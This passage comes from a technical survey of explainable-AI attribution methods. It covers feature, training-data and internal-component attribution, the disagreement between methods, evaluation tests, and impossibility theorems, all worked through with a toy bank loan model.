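The correlations between the first two groups were close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02) with signs taken into account, but rose to as much as 0.35 when signs were ignored.

Higgs and colleagues also built a reference explanation for each group from the Lorenz equations, without using the network. All three references start from the derivative of the physical system. The first uses it directly, the second multiplies it by the current state, and the third adds it up along a path from a baseline. The methods have a common mathematical source, as Scholbeck and colleagues maintain, but substituting one for another can give an unrelated answer.

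The gradient may even be better than an attribution for someone who wants to influence an outcome. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) considers the function x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), where the output is 2. Integrated Gradients credits each feature with 1. If a scientist read these attributions as a direction and raised both features equally, the output would not change. The gradient, (1, −1), gives a direction that does change it. The attributions are still correct as contributions, since each feature adds 1 to the output, but it would be a mistake to use them as advice on how to change it.

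### Populations, examples and concepts

Global sensitivity measures depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. In the loan model, income alone explains 53% of the variance when half the population has high savings. If 90% had high savings and income stayed evenly split, income alone would explain 88%, even though the bank's formula would be the same.

Sensitivity analysts study this dependence. Most attribution methods also depend on a baseline or a population, but logic-based explanations do not. For example, low income guarantees refusal at this bank regardless of how many people have high savings. A population average cannot express such a guarantee for combinations that never occur in the population.

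The result also depends on which variables are chosen as inputs. Gao and Zhao give an example with three variables, each −1 or 1, whose product is always 1. Since x₂ always equals x₁x₃, the output can be written as either. If the inputs are x₁ and x₂, x₁ explains none of the output, but if they are x₁ and x₃, the total index of x₁ is 1. A sensitivity analysis therefore has to specify the function and its inputs as well as the population.

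Samek and Müller describe methods that don't start from the features. Some explain a model with representative training examples, and others show what a part of a network has learned. Scholbeck and colleagues can include some of these methods because their system contains the learner and its training data. If the bank removes one past customer from the data, retrains the model and records the change in the applicant's score, it has carried out a sensitivity analysis of the learner. But showing the applicant a typical past customer for comparison is not a sensitivity analysis, and neither is naming the concept that a neuron detects. Someone has to find the concept before an analyst can measure how much the output depends on it.

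### Five frameworks compared

The other unifying frameworks cover less and prove more about what they cover.

| Framework | Covers | Leaves out | Main proved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis (Scholbeck and colleagues; Borgonovo and colleagues) | almost any account of how inputs affect predictions, errors or training | unsupervised learning, causes of real outcomes | none for the general claim; links between gradients, Shapley values and variance |
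| Removal (Covert and colleagues) | 26 methods that withhold features | methods that only compute gradients | only conditional removal keeps predictions consistent with the population |
| Local approximation (Han and colleagues) | eight methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM | no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood |
| Decomposition (Fumagalli and colleagues) | pure, partial and full effects for predictions, variance and error | counterfactuals, retraining, part of LIME | the three kinds of removal agree under stated conditions |
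| Necessity and sufficiency (Watson and colleagues; Ignatiev and colleagues) | SHAP for yes-or-no outputs, Anchors, counterfactuals | gradients, the size of a change in a score | all the smallest guarantees together determine all the smallest possible changes, and vice versa |

KernelSHAP fits all five frameworks, but Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search fits only the first and the last. Only the last framework includes theorems about counterfactual changes.

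The theorems in the first and fourth rows are largely the same mathematically. With a fixed baseline, the finite-change terms of Borgonovo and colleagues are the interactions that Fumagalli and colleagues calculate with the Möbius transform. A feature's pure effect is the effect of changing it alone, and its full effect also includes all its interactions. Sensitivity analysts used this decomposition long before anyone applied it to machine learning, which is a good reason to credit them. But the proofs depend on the decomposition, whether or not it is called sensitivity analysis.

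## Do the same classes cover training data and the inside of a network?

The attribution methods compared so far score a model's input features. But the applicant's score also depends on the past customer records used to train the model, and on the internal parts that compute the score from her income and savings. Data attribution scores training examples by their effect on a prediction. Component attribution scores internal parts such as neurons or layers. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks.

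The position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that these three kinds of attribution differ mainly in what they score. Separate research communities developed them, but all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The table gives one method for each combination.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
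|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | activation patching |
| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

The rows overlap. LIME and datamodels both fit a linear model to the results of perturbations, so they also belong in the top row, as the paper acknowledges.

### Crediting past customers

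Suppose the bank estimates the applicant's score as the average of three past customers with low income and low savings, who scored −1, −3 and −5. Leave-one-out retraining removes one record, trains the model again and measures the change:

Inf(z) = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained without z)

where m is the output of interest, here the applicant's score. Without the customer who scored −5, the average rises from −3 to −2, so that record has an influence of −1.

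Retraining a large model once per example takes too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate how the trained parameters would respond if one example counted slightly less. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give this response as

r(z) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. Dividing r by the number of examples approximates the effect of removing z completely. If ℓ is half the squared error, the customer who scored −5 has a gradient of 2 and H is 1. The predicted rise is therefore 2/3 of a point, when the real one is a full point. With 1,000 records, the same approximation would be off by only 0.1%.

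Datamodels train models on many subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples used. The three pairs of customers have averages of −2, −3 and −4, which the coefficients −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 reproduce exactly. But for all three customers, the formula predicts −4.5, while their average is −3. As with LIME, the choice of neighbourhood determines where the formula is accurate.

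### Patching the bank's network

For component attribution, we need to know how the bank's network calculates the score. Suppose it first computes a gate g = 1 + x₁ and a savings term s = 2x₂, then outputs 3x₁ + g·s, which is the loan formula in a different form.

Activation patching runs a network on two inputs and copies an internal value, or activation, from one run into the other. For the refused applicant, the gate is 0 and the savings term is −2. For the successful applicant, both are 2.

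| Copied into the refused applicant's run | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −3 | 0 |
| gate | −7 | −4 |
| savings term | −3 | 0 |
| gate and savings term | 1 | +4 |

Every patch requires another run of the network. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the single patches at once by multiplying the difference between each activation's two values by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For the gate, this is 2 × (−2) = −4, and for the savings term it is 4 × 0 = 0. Both estimates are exact because the score is linear in each part separately. The method fails if the output is the yes-or-no decision. Copying the direct income term, 3x₁, would raise the score to 3 and get her the loan, but the gradient of the decision is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

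COAR scores each component so that the scores of a set add up to the effect of removing the whole set. These sums leave out interactions between components. In the table, the separate effects add up to −4, but the joint effect is +4.

Han and colleagues treated DeepLIFT's dependence on a network's structure as a defect, but component attribution has to depend on structure, because networks that compute the same function can have different parts.

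### How accurate is the gradient shortcut?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching in five families of language models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, a fact or a larger number. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

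| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is now the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation. It accounts for the curvature of everything between the component and the output, which was the main source of error in the experiments. The curvature of the component itself hardly predicted the error. The correction can make the estimate worse when the change is too large for a single step, as for Pythia on names. It barely helped on facts.

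These errors can hide important parts. One unit in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest effect under real patching, but the shortcut underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The position paper listed no such second-order method for components and suggested borrowing one from feature and data attribution. Zhang and Wang's correction fills that gap, which supports the claim that the grid can help identify useful research. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another fix borrowed from feature attribution. Where the gradient is close to zero, this fix averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does for features.

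In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested the shortcut on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and compared the estimated and real effects of patching selected layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 for π0.5. For several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect was almost zero, but the real effect was strongly negative. Two models are too few to show which design makes the shortcut reliable, but researchers need to check it on each new model.

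### What carries over

Baselines matter in all three columns. In activation patching, the baseline is the run that supplies the copied values. *Integrated Influence* (2025) criticises most data attribution methods for having no baseline, and adds up influence along a path from an uninformative dataset to the real one.

Training examples and parts of a network can also interact, as features do. The gate and the savings term have an interaction of 4 − (−4) − 0 = 8, the same eight points that the applicant gains only by changing both income and savings. Researchers have used the Shapley value to divide such effects among training examples or neurons. The computation grows as quickly as it does for features, and each set of training examples also requires training a new model.

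According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), papers on data attribution usually disagree because they study different counterfactuals, and less often because one estimator is better than another. Papers on feature attribution likewise usually disagree because they choose different value functions.

However, placing methods in the same row of the grid does not prove that they compute the same thing. The position paper only hypothesizes that definitions like Han and colleagues' could unify the methods in each of the other two columns.

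### The same data can produce different models

Hiding an applicant's income leaves the bank's model unchanged, but removing a past customer from the training data means training a new model. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models. *f-INE* (2025) found that three popular methods, including influence functions, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed.

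Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore measure how an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. Scores based on averages would not show that increase in variability.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predict how one particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data with the same starting parameters and order of examples. Their method calculates the exact gradient through every step of training. To test it, they removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the model's predicted errors with its actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For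 Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

Part of this gap may come from the test, because the older methods predict an average over newly trained models. As *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out, a score this precise describes only the training run that produced it and may not hold for another. It suits a bank that wants to know how a record affected its current model, but a bank that plans to train a new model needs an average over many runs.

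### Components that compensate for one another

GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, units that move information between words, help produce that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

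This resembles the "1 OR 1" example, but a network is harder to analyze. The applicant's savings stay the same when someone hides her income, whereas later components in a network respond to the altered output of earlier ones. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect both before and after removing the three main heads. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. They describe the joint effects with the Möbius transform, so the mathematics of feature interactions still applies.

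Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They gradually weakened a signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 responded linearly, and most of those had already opposed the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal just removes that opposition. This is good evidence that those units don't switch on, but the sample contained only units linked to words for truth or falsity. Whether or not backups switch on, measuring a component only in the intact model can mislead about its role.

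### States that the network never reaches

Patching the gate gave the applicant a score of −7, which no real applicant gets. The gate came from someone with high income, while the direct income term still came from someone with low income. Shuffling a column of data causes a similar problem.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem is hard to avoid. If a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough patches, the same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so that the patch produces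 the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so they knew which patches relied on them. Simple measures of distance from natural activations often did worse than chance at identifying these patches. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search method on a grammar task. The risk therefore varies by model and method. The low figures are not conclusive because the test can miss pathways whose units all stay within their normal ranges.

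### Why text strains the classes

One difficulty with feature attribution for language models is that deleting a word can leave text few people would write. Deleting "bad" from the earlier film review, for example, leaves "The acting was, but the movie enjoyable". Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe versions of LIME and SHAP for language models and note that it is unclear which baseline should replace a missing word. *ICE* (2026) reports that even the results of tests of an explanation's accuracy depend on whether the tester deletes words or replaces them.

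The output is also a sequence instead of one number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. The log-probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, all earlier tokens of y)

An analyst can explain one term of this sum or all of it, and can give credit to the prompt alone or also to the words the model has already generated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black".

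Nguyen measured the effect by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a language model, as it answered 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. The question had also shaped those tokens, so its lower share doesn't mean it mattered less. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with a graph of attributions over the generated reasoning. On two question datasets, this method did better than the ordinary versions of five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons. But those tests replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, so they also relied on unusual text.

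### Credit or mechanism?

Some researchers object that explaining a mechanism is a different aim from assigning credit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "explaining why by explaining how" for explanations that identify the process behind a result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates mechanistic interpretability from input attribution and says that data attribution is generally not a tool for mechanistic analysis, but that other methods can support such analysis.

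The position paper replies that the fields can keep their own aims and still share techniques. Recent methods combine the paper's columns. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the behaviour of internal units back to training examples, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links a prediction to regions of training images, such as the stripes of a particular zebra.

The objection is still right about the limits of what scores can explain. In the bank's network, patching gives the gate a score of −4 and the savings term a score of 0, but you can't tell from these scores that the network multiplies the two. Someone who had only the scores would expect patching both to have an effect of −4. The actual effect is +4, which they could work out if they knew about the multiplication.

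## Can we tell which explanation is right?

People who use explanation methods often apply several of them to the same prediction, so they notice when the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns contributions. They instead compared the top five to ten features, their order and their signs.

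Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement: the share of the top k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement: the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement: the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign.

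The other two measures are a rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Two of the three answers about the refused loan applicant agree perfectly on all six measures. One gives income −3 and savings −2, and the other gives them −2 and −1, but both rank income first and savings second, and all the signs are negative. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't mean that two methods measure the same thing.

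The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One table, COMPAS, described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On the photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

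Some of these figures depend on the number of features. COMPAS has seven, so any two sets of five share at least three, and feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Much of the disagreement was also predictable. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure a rate of change, agreed with each other. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which measure a contribution, also agreed with each other but conflicted with the first pair. Higgs and colleagues found the same division in 2026.

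In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants who saw a conflict chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen people said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate.

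Intuition is an unreliable way to judge an explanation. If a heat map highlights the background of a photograph, the method may have failed, or the network may really be using the background. If the network is using the background, someone who rejects the heat map because it looks strange will keep trusting a faulty model.

### Forty-one kinds of test

Researchers have proposed many automatic tests of explanations that do not rely on intuition. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduced such tests or variants of them, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. They classify the tests by type of explanation, such as feature attributions or examples, and by how far the tester has to intervene. They also classify them by the quality under test: brevity, plausibility to people, coverage, fidelity to the model, similar explanations for similar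 inputs, stable results across repeated runs, or efficiency.

| What the tester needs | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| only the explanation and the input | count the features it names | 13 |
| the model's outputs or internal values | check that a counterfactual changes the decision | 13 |
| altered inputs | delete the top features | 7 |
| altered models | retrain or randomise the model | 6 |
| special data or models | compare with a known answer | 2 |

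Fidelity is the quality closest to an explanation being right, and 18 groups of tests target it directly. Dembinsky and colleagues consider it the most important quality but find no accepted way to measure it. Few of the tests have a threshold for a good score, so the reviewers recommend using several and comparing the results with those of random explanations. They did not run the tests, so their review does not show which tests agree.

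### Each test makes its own choice

The deletion tests in Covert et al. and Fel et al. remove the top-ranked features first, so the output should change faster when the explanation is better. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the features back, most important first, which is equivalent to deleting the least important first. If the explanation is good, a few features should be enough to preserve the prediction.

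Both tests need a rule for removing a feature, and that rule can determine which explanation does better. Suppose again that shoe size copies income in the bank's population. Shapley values with marginal removal rank the applicant's features as income, savings, shoe size. With conditional removal, income and shoe size tie for first and savings come last. The table shows her average score before the test and after each deletion.

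| Order of deletion | Marginal test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| income, savings, shoe size | −3, −2, 0, 0 | −3, −3, −3, 0 |
| income, shoe size, savings | −3, −2, −2, 0 | −3, −3, −2, 0 |

In each test, marginal or conditional, the ranking of the same type moves her score to the mean faster. Covert and colleagues saw the same pattern when they deleted pixels from images of handwritten digits. The tester also has to choose whether to delete single pixels or patches.

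In the Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test, from 2019, the tester deletes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining has the same weakness here as when it is used to compute an importance score. In the example with the copied shoe size, an explanation that ranks income first would score poorly, because the new model does not need income. Dembinsky and colleagues add that the test measures how well a method does on average, not whether any single explanation is right.

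In another test, from 2018, the tester replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. If an explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned. The tester still has to choose which layers to randomise and how to measure similarity. This test can expose a useless method, but it cannot help us choose among the three explanations of the applicant's refusal, because all three depend on the bank's coefficients.

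A related test recodes the inputs without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank writes low as 0 and high as 2, instead of −1 and +1, and adjusts its formula so that every score stays the same. Gradient × input then gives the applicant's income a credit of 0 instead of −1, because her income is written as 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if its reference is recoded too, but software that always uses zero as the reference would give both her features a credit of 0.

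The most common approach, used in 119 of the publications, is to compare an explanation with a known answer. In 69 of them, the answer comes from human annotations, such as the outline of an animal in a photograph. These annotations show what people find plausible, but a model may rely on something else. The other 50 use artificial data, such as images in which the researchers planted a trigger that determines the label.

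Artificial data come closest to a fair standard, but a model can still predict the right labels from features other than those that determine them, as the bank did when it used shoe size in place of income. Even full knowledge of the model may not settle which explanation is right. We know the whole loan formula, and the three answers still differ. Some tests treat the known formula's gradients or Shapley values as the correct explanation, which favours the methods that compute them. Another 19 publications compare one explanation method with another, often SHAP, so any flaws in the reference method affect their results.

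### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Better tests would not remove a more basic limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies someone who uses an attribution to infer how the model behaves near the input. This person has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 1/2 for both.

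The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For any such method, and any way of reading its result,

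specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than the coin.

For example, suppose two banks score people on income alone, and the reference income is £20,000. Both give 2 points at £20,000 and 5 points at £30,000, so a complete method has to credit someone who earns £30,000 with +3 at either bank. But the first bank's score rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at £25,000 and then falls. A small pay rise would raise this person's score at the first bank and lower it at the second, and we can't tell from the +3 which bank it came from.

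The proof generalises this construction by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing the model elsewhere until the baseline average produces any desired attribution. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near a person and receive the same attribution, or behave identically there and receive different ones. This failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user cares about, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a failure only in some other neighbourhood.

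The theorem applies only if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such bends, as ordinary neural networks are. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood, and features must take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover the loan model, where income has only two levels. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem instead concerns what a reader can infer from the results of methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which do meet its two requirements.

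The least favourable model may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, varied each feature by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

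These questions are local, so they suit local methods. For a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient is even a perfect test of whether a model responds to a feature. But people also use SHAP for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. Without further assumptions about the model, values near zero cannot justify that conclusion, though the theorem does not show that it was false.

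*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead of single features. This would end the dispute over the applicant, since all three methods give income and savings a combined credit of −3, but she would no longer learn how much credit each one gets separately.

### Does an explanation narrow down the model?

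Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider what a person knows before and after receiving an explanation. Suppose the applicant knows the score that the bank's model gave her and that the model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that fits this knowledge. It is informative if the models that remain also form a less complex set.

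The measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity, which shows how well a set F of models can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

We can calculate it for the four possible applicants with n = 1. Suppose the applicant knows only her own score and that all scores lie between −1 and 1. We draw one of the four at random and toss a coin for the label. For each of the other three applicants, some possible model outputs exactly that label, which contributes 1. Her own score is fixed, so it contributes 0 on average. R₁ is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4.

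Now the bank tells her that someone with high income and high savings would get the loan. That person's score can no longer be negative, so it contributes 1 if the label is +1 and 0 if it is −1, or 1/2 on average. R₁ falls to 5/8, so the counterfactual is informative.

If income and savings can take any value, the counterfactual is non-trivial but no longer informative. The chance of drawing exactly the person it describes is zero, and a flexible model can approve that person while treating everyone else in any way, so R₁ stays the same. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations of continuous inputs.

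| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the score changes at a limited rate and the bank discloses the counterfactual's score |

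The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the population. With marginal removal, a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall mean and on inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep tree can fit any finite sample of other people with tiny leaves that avoid those inputs, and still have the required mean. A shallow tree can't do this for every sample, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves and each fact it fits uses up some of that capacity.

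Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth because they describe a whole region of inputs. An anchor with a precision of 1 guarantees the same decision for everyone its rule covers. A counterfactual that is provably the closest guarantees that everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the same decision as the applicant. Search algorithms usually return a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest.

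The simplicity has to be of the right kind. If a bank adds tiny, steep ripples to a linear score, almost every decision stays the same, but the gradient at a single point reflects only the ripples. Copied features cause a similar problem for SHAP. If two features always match, marginal SHAP values depend on inputs where they differ, which never occur, so the values may reveal nothing about real people.

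A bank can also keep its model unchanged and add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, for any two inputs within distance r of the person, their explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between them. With this guarantee, gradients are informative for every differentiable model with bounded gradients.

The loan formula meets the condition with δ = 2 everywhere. If the applicant knew this and her gradient, 1 and 0, she could calculate that raising her income by 0.1 would put her score between −2.91 and −2.89. For high income and high savings together, the same calculation gives a score between −9 and 7. The real score is 7, but she couldn't tell from this range whether she would get the loan. An explanation can be informative and still not be enough to answer a particular question. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the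 amount of information to later work.

### Narrower questions

Neither theorem shows that an attribution is wrong. The applicant's Shapley values of −2 and −1 correctly divide the difference between her score and the mean, given the chosen value function. But an explanation can be right about one decision and still be uninformative about the model. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, for example, SHAP gives exactly each feature's contribution minus its average. Günther and colleagues prove that these values are still uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth, because one person's values barely restrict how the model treats others.

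They anticipate the objection that users may only want to understand one decision. They reply that practical methods also examine the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily contains information about those inputs, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. The first point is correct, since the applicant's Shapley values depend on the scores of all four possible applicants. But she may not want to reconstruct those scores. She can learn from a single counterfactual that high income and high savings would get her the loan, whether or not the counterfactual reduces the complexity of anything.

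For questions about specific changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the altered inputs. The applicant's case takes three runs, one with high income, one with high savings, and one with both. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%.

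The theorems matter most to auditors, who want to infer from a few explanations how a bank treats people they have not examined. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more uninformative explanations does not help if the model could be any function. They doubt that current local methods satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. An auditor would then also have to check that assurance, which requires access to the model as well as its explanations.
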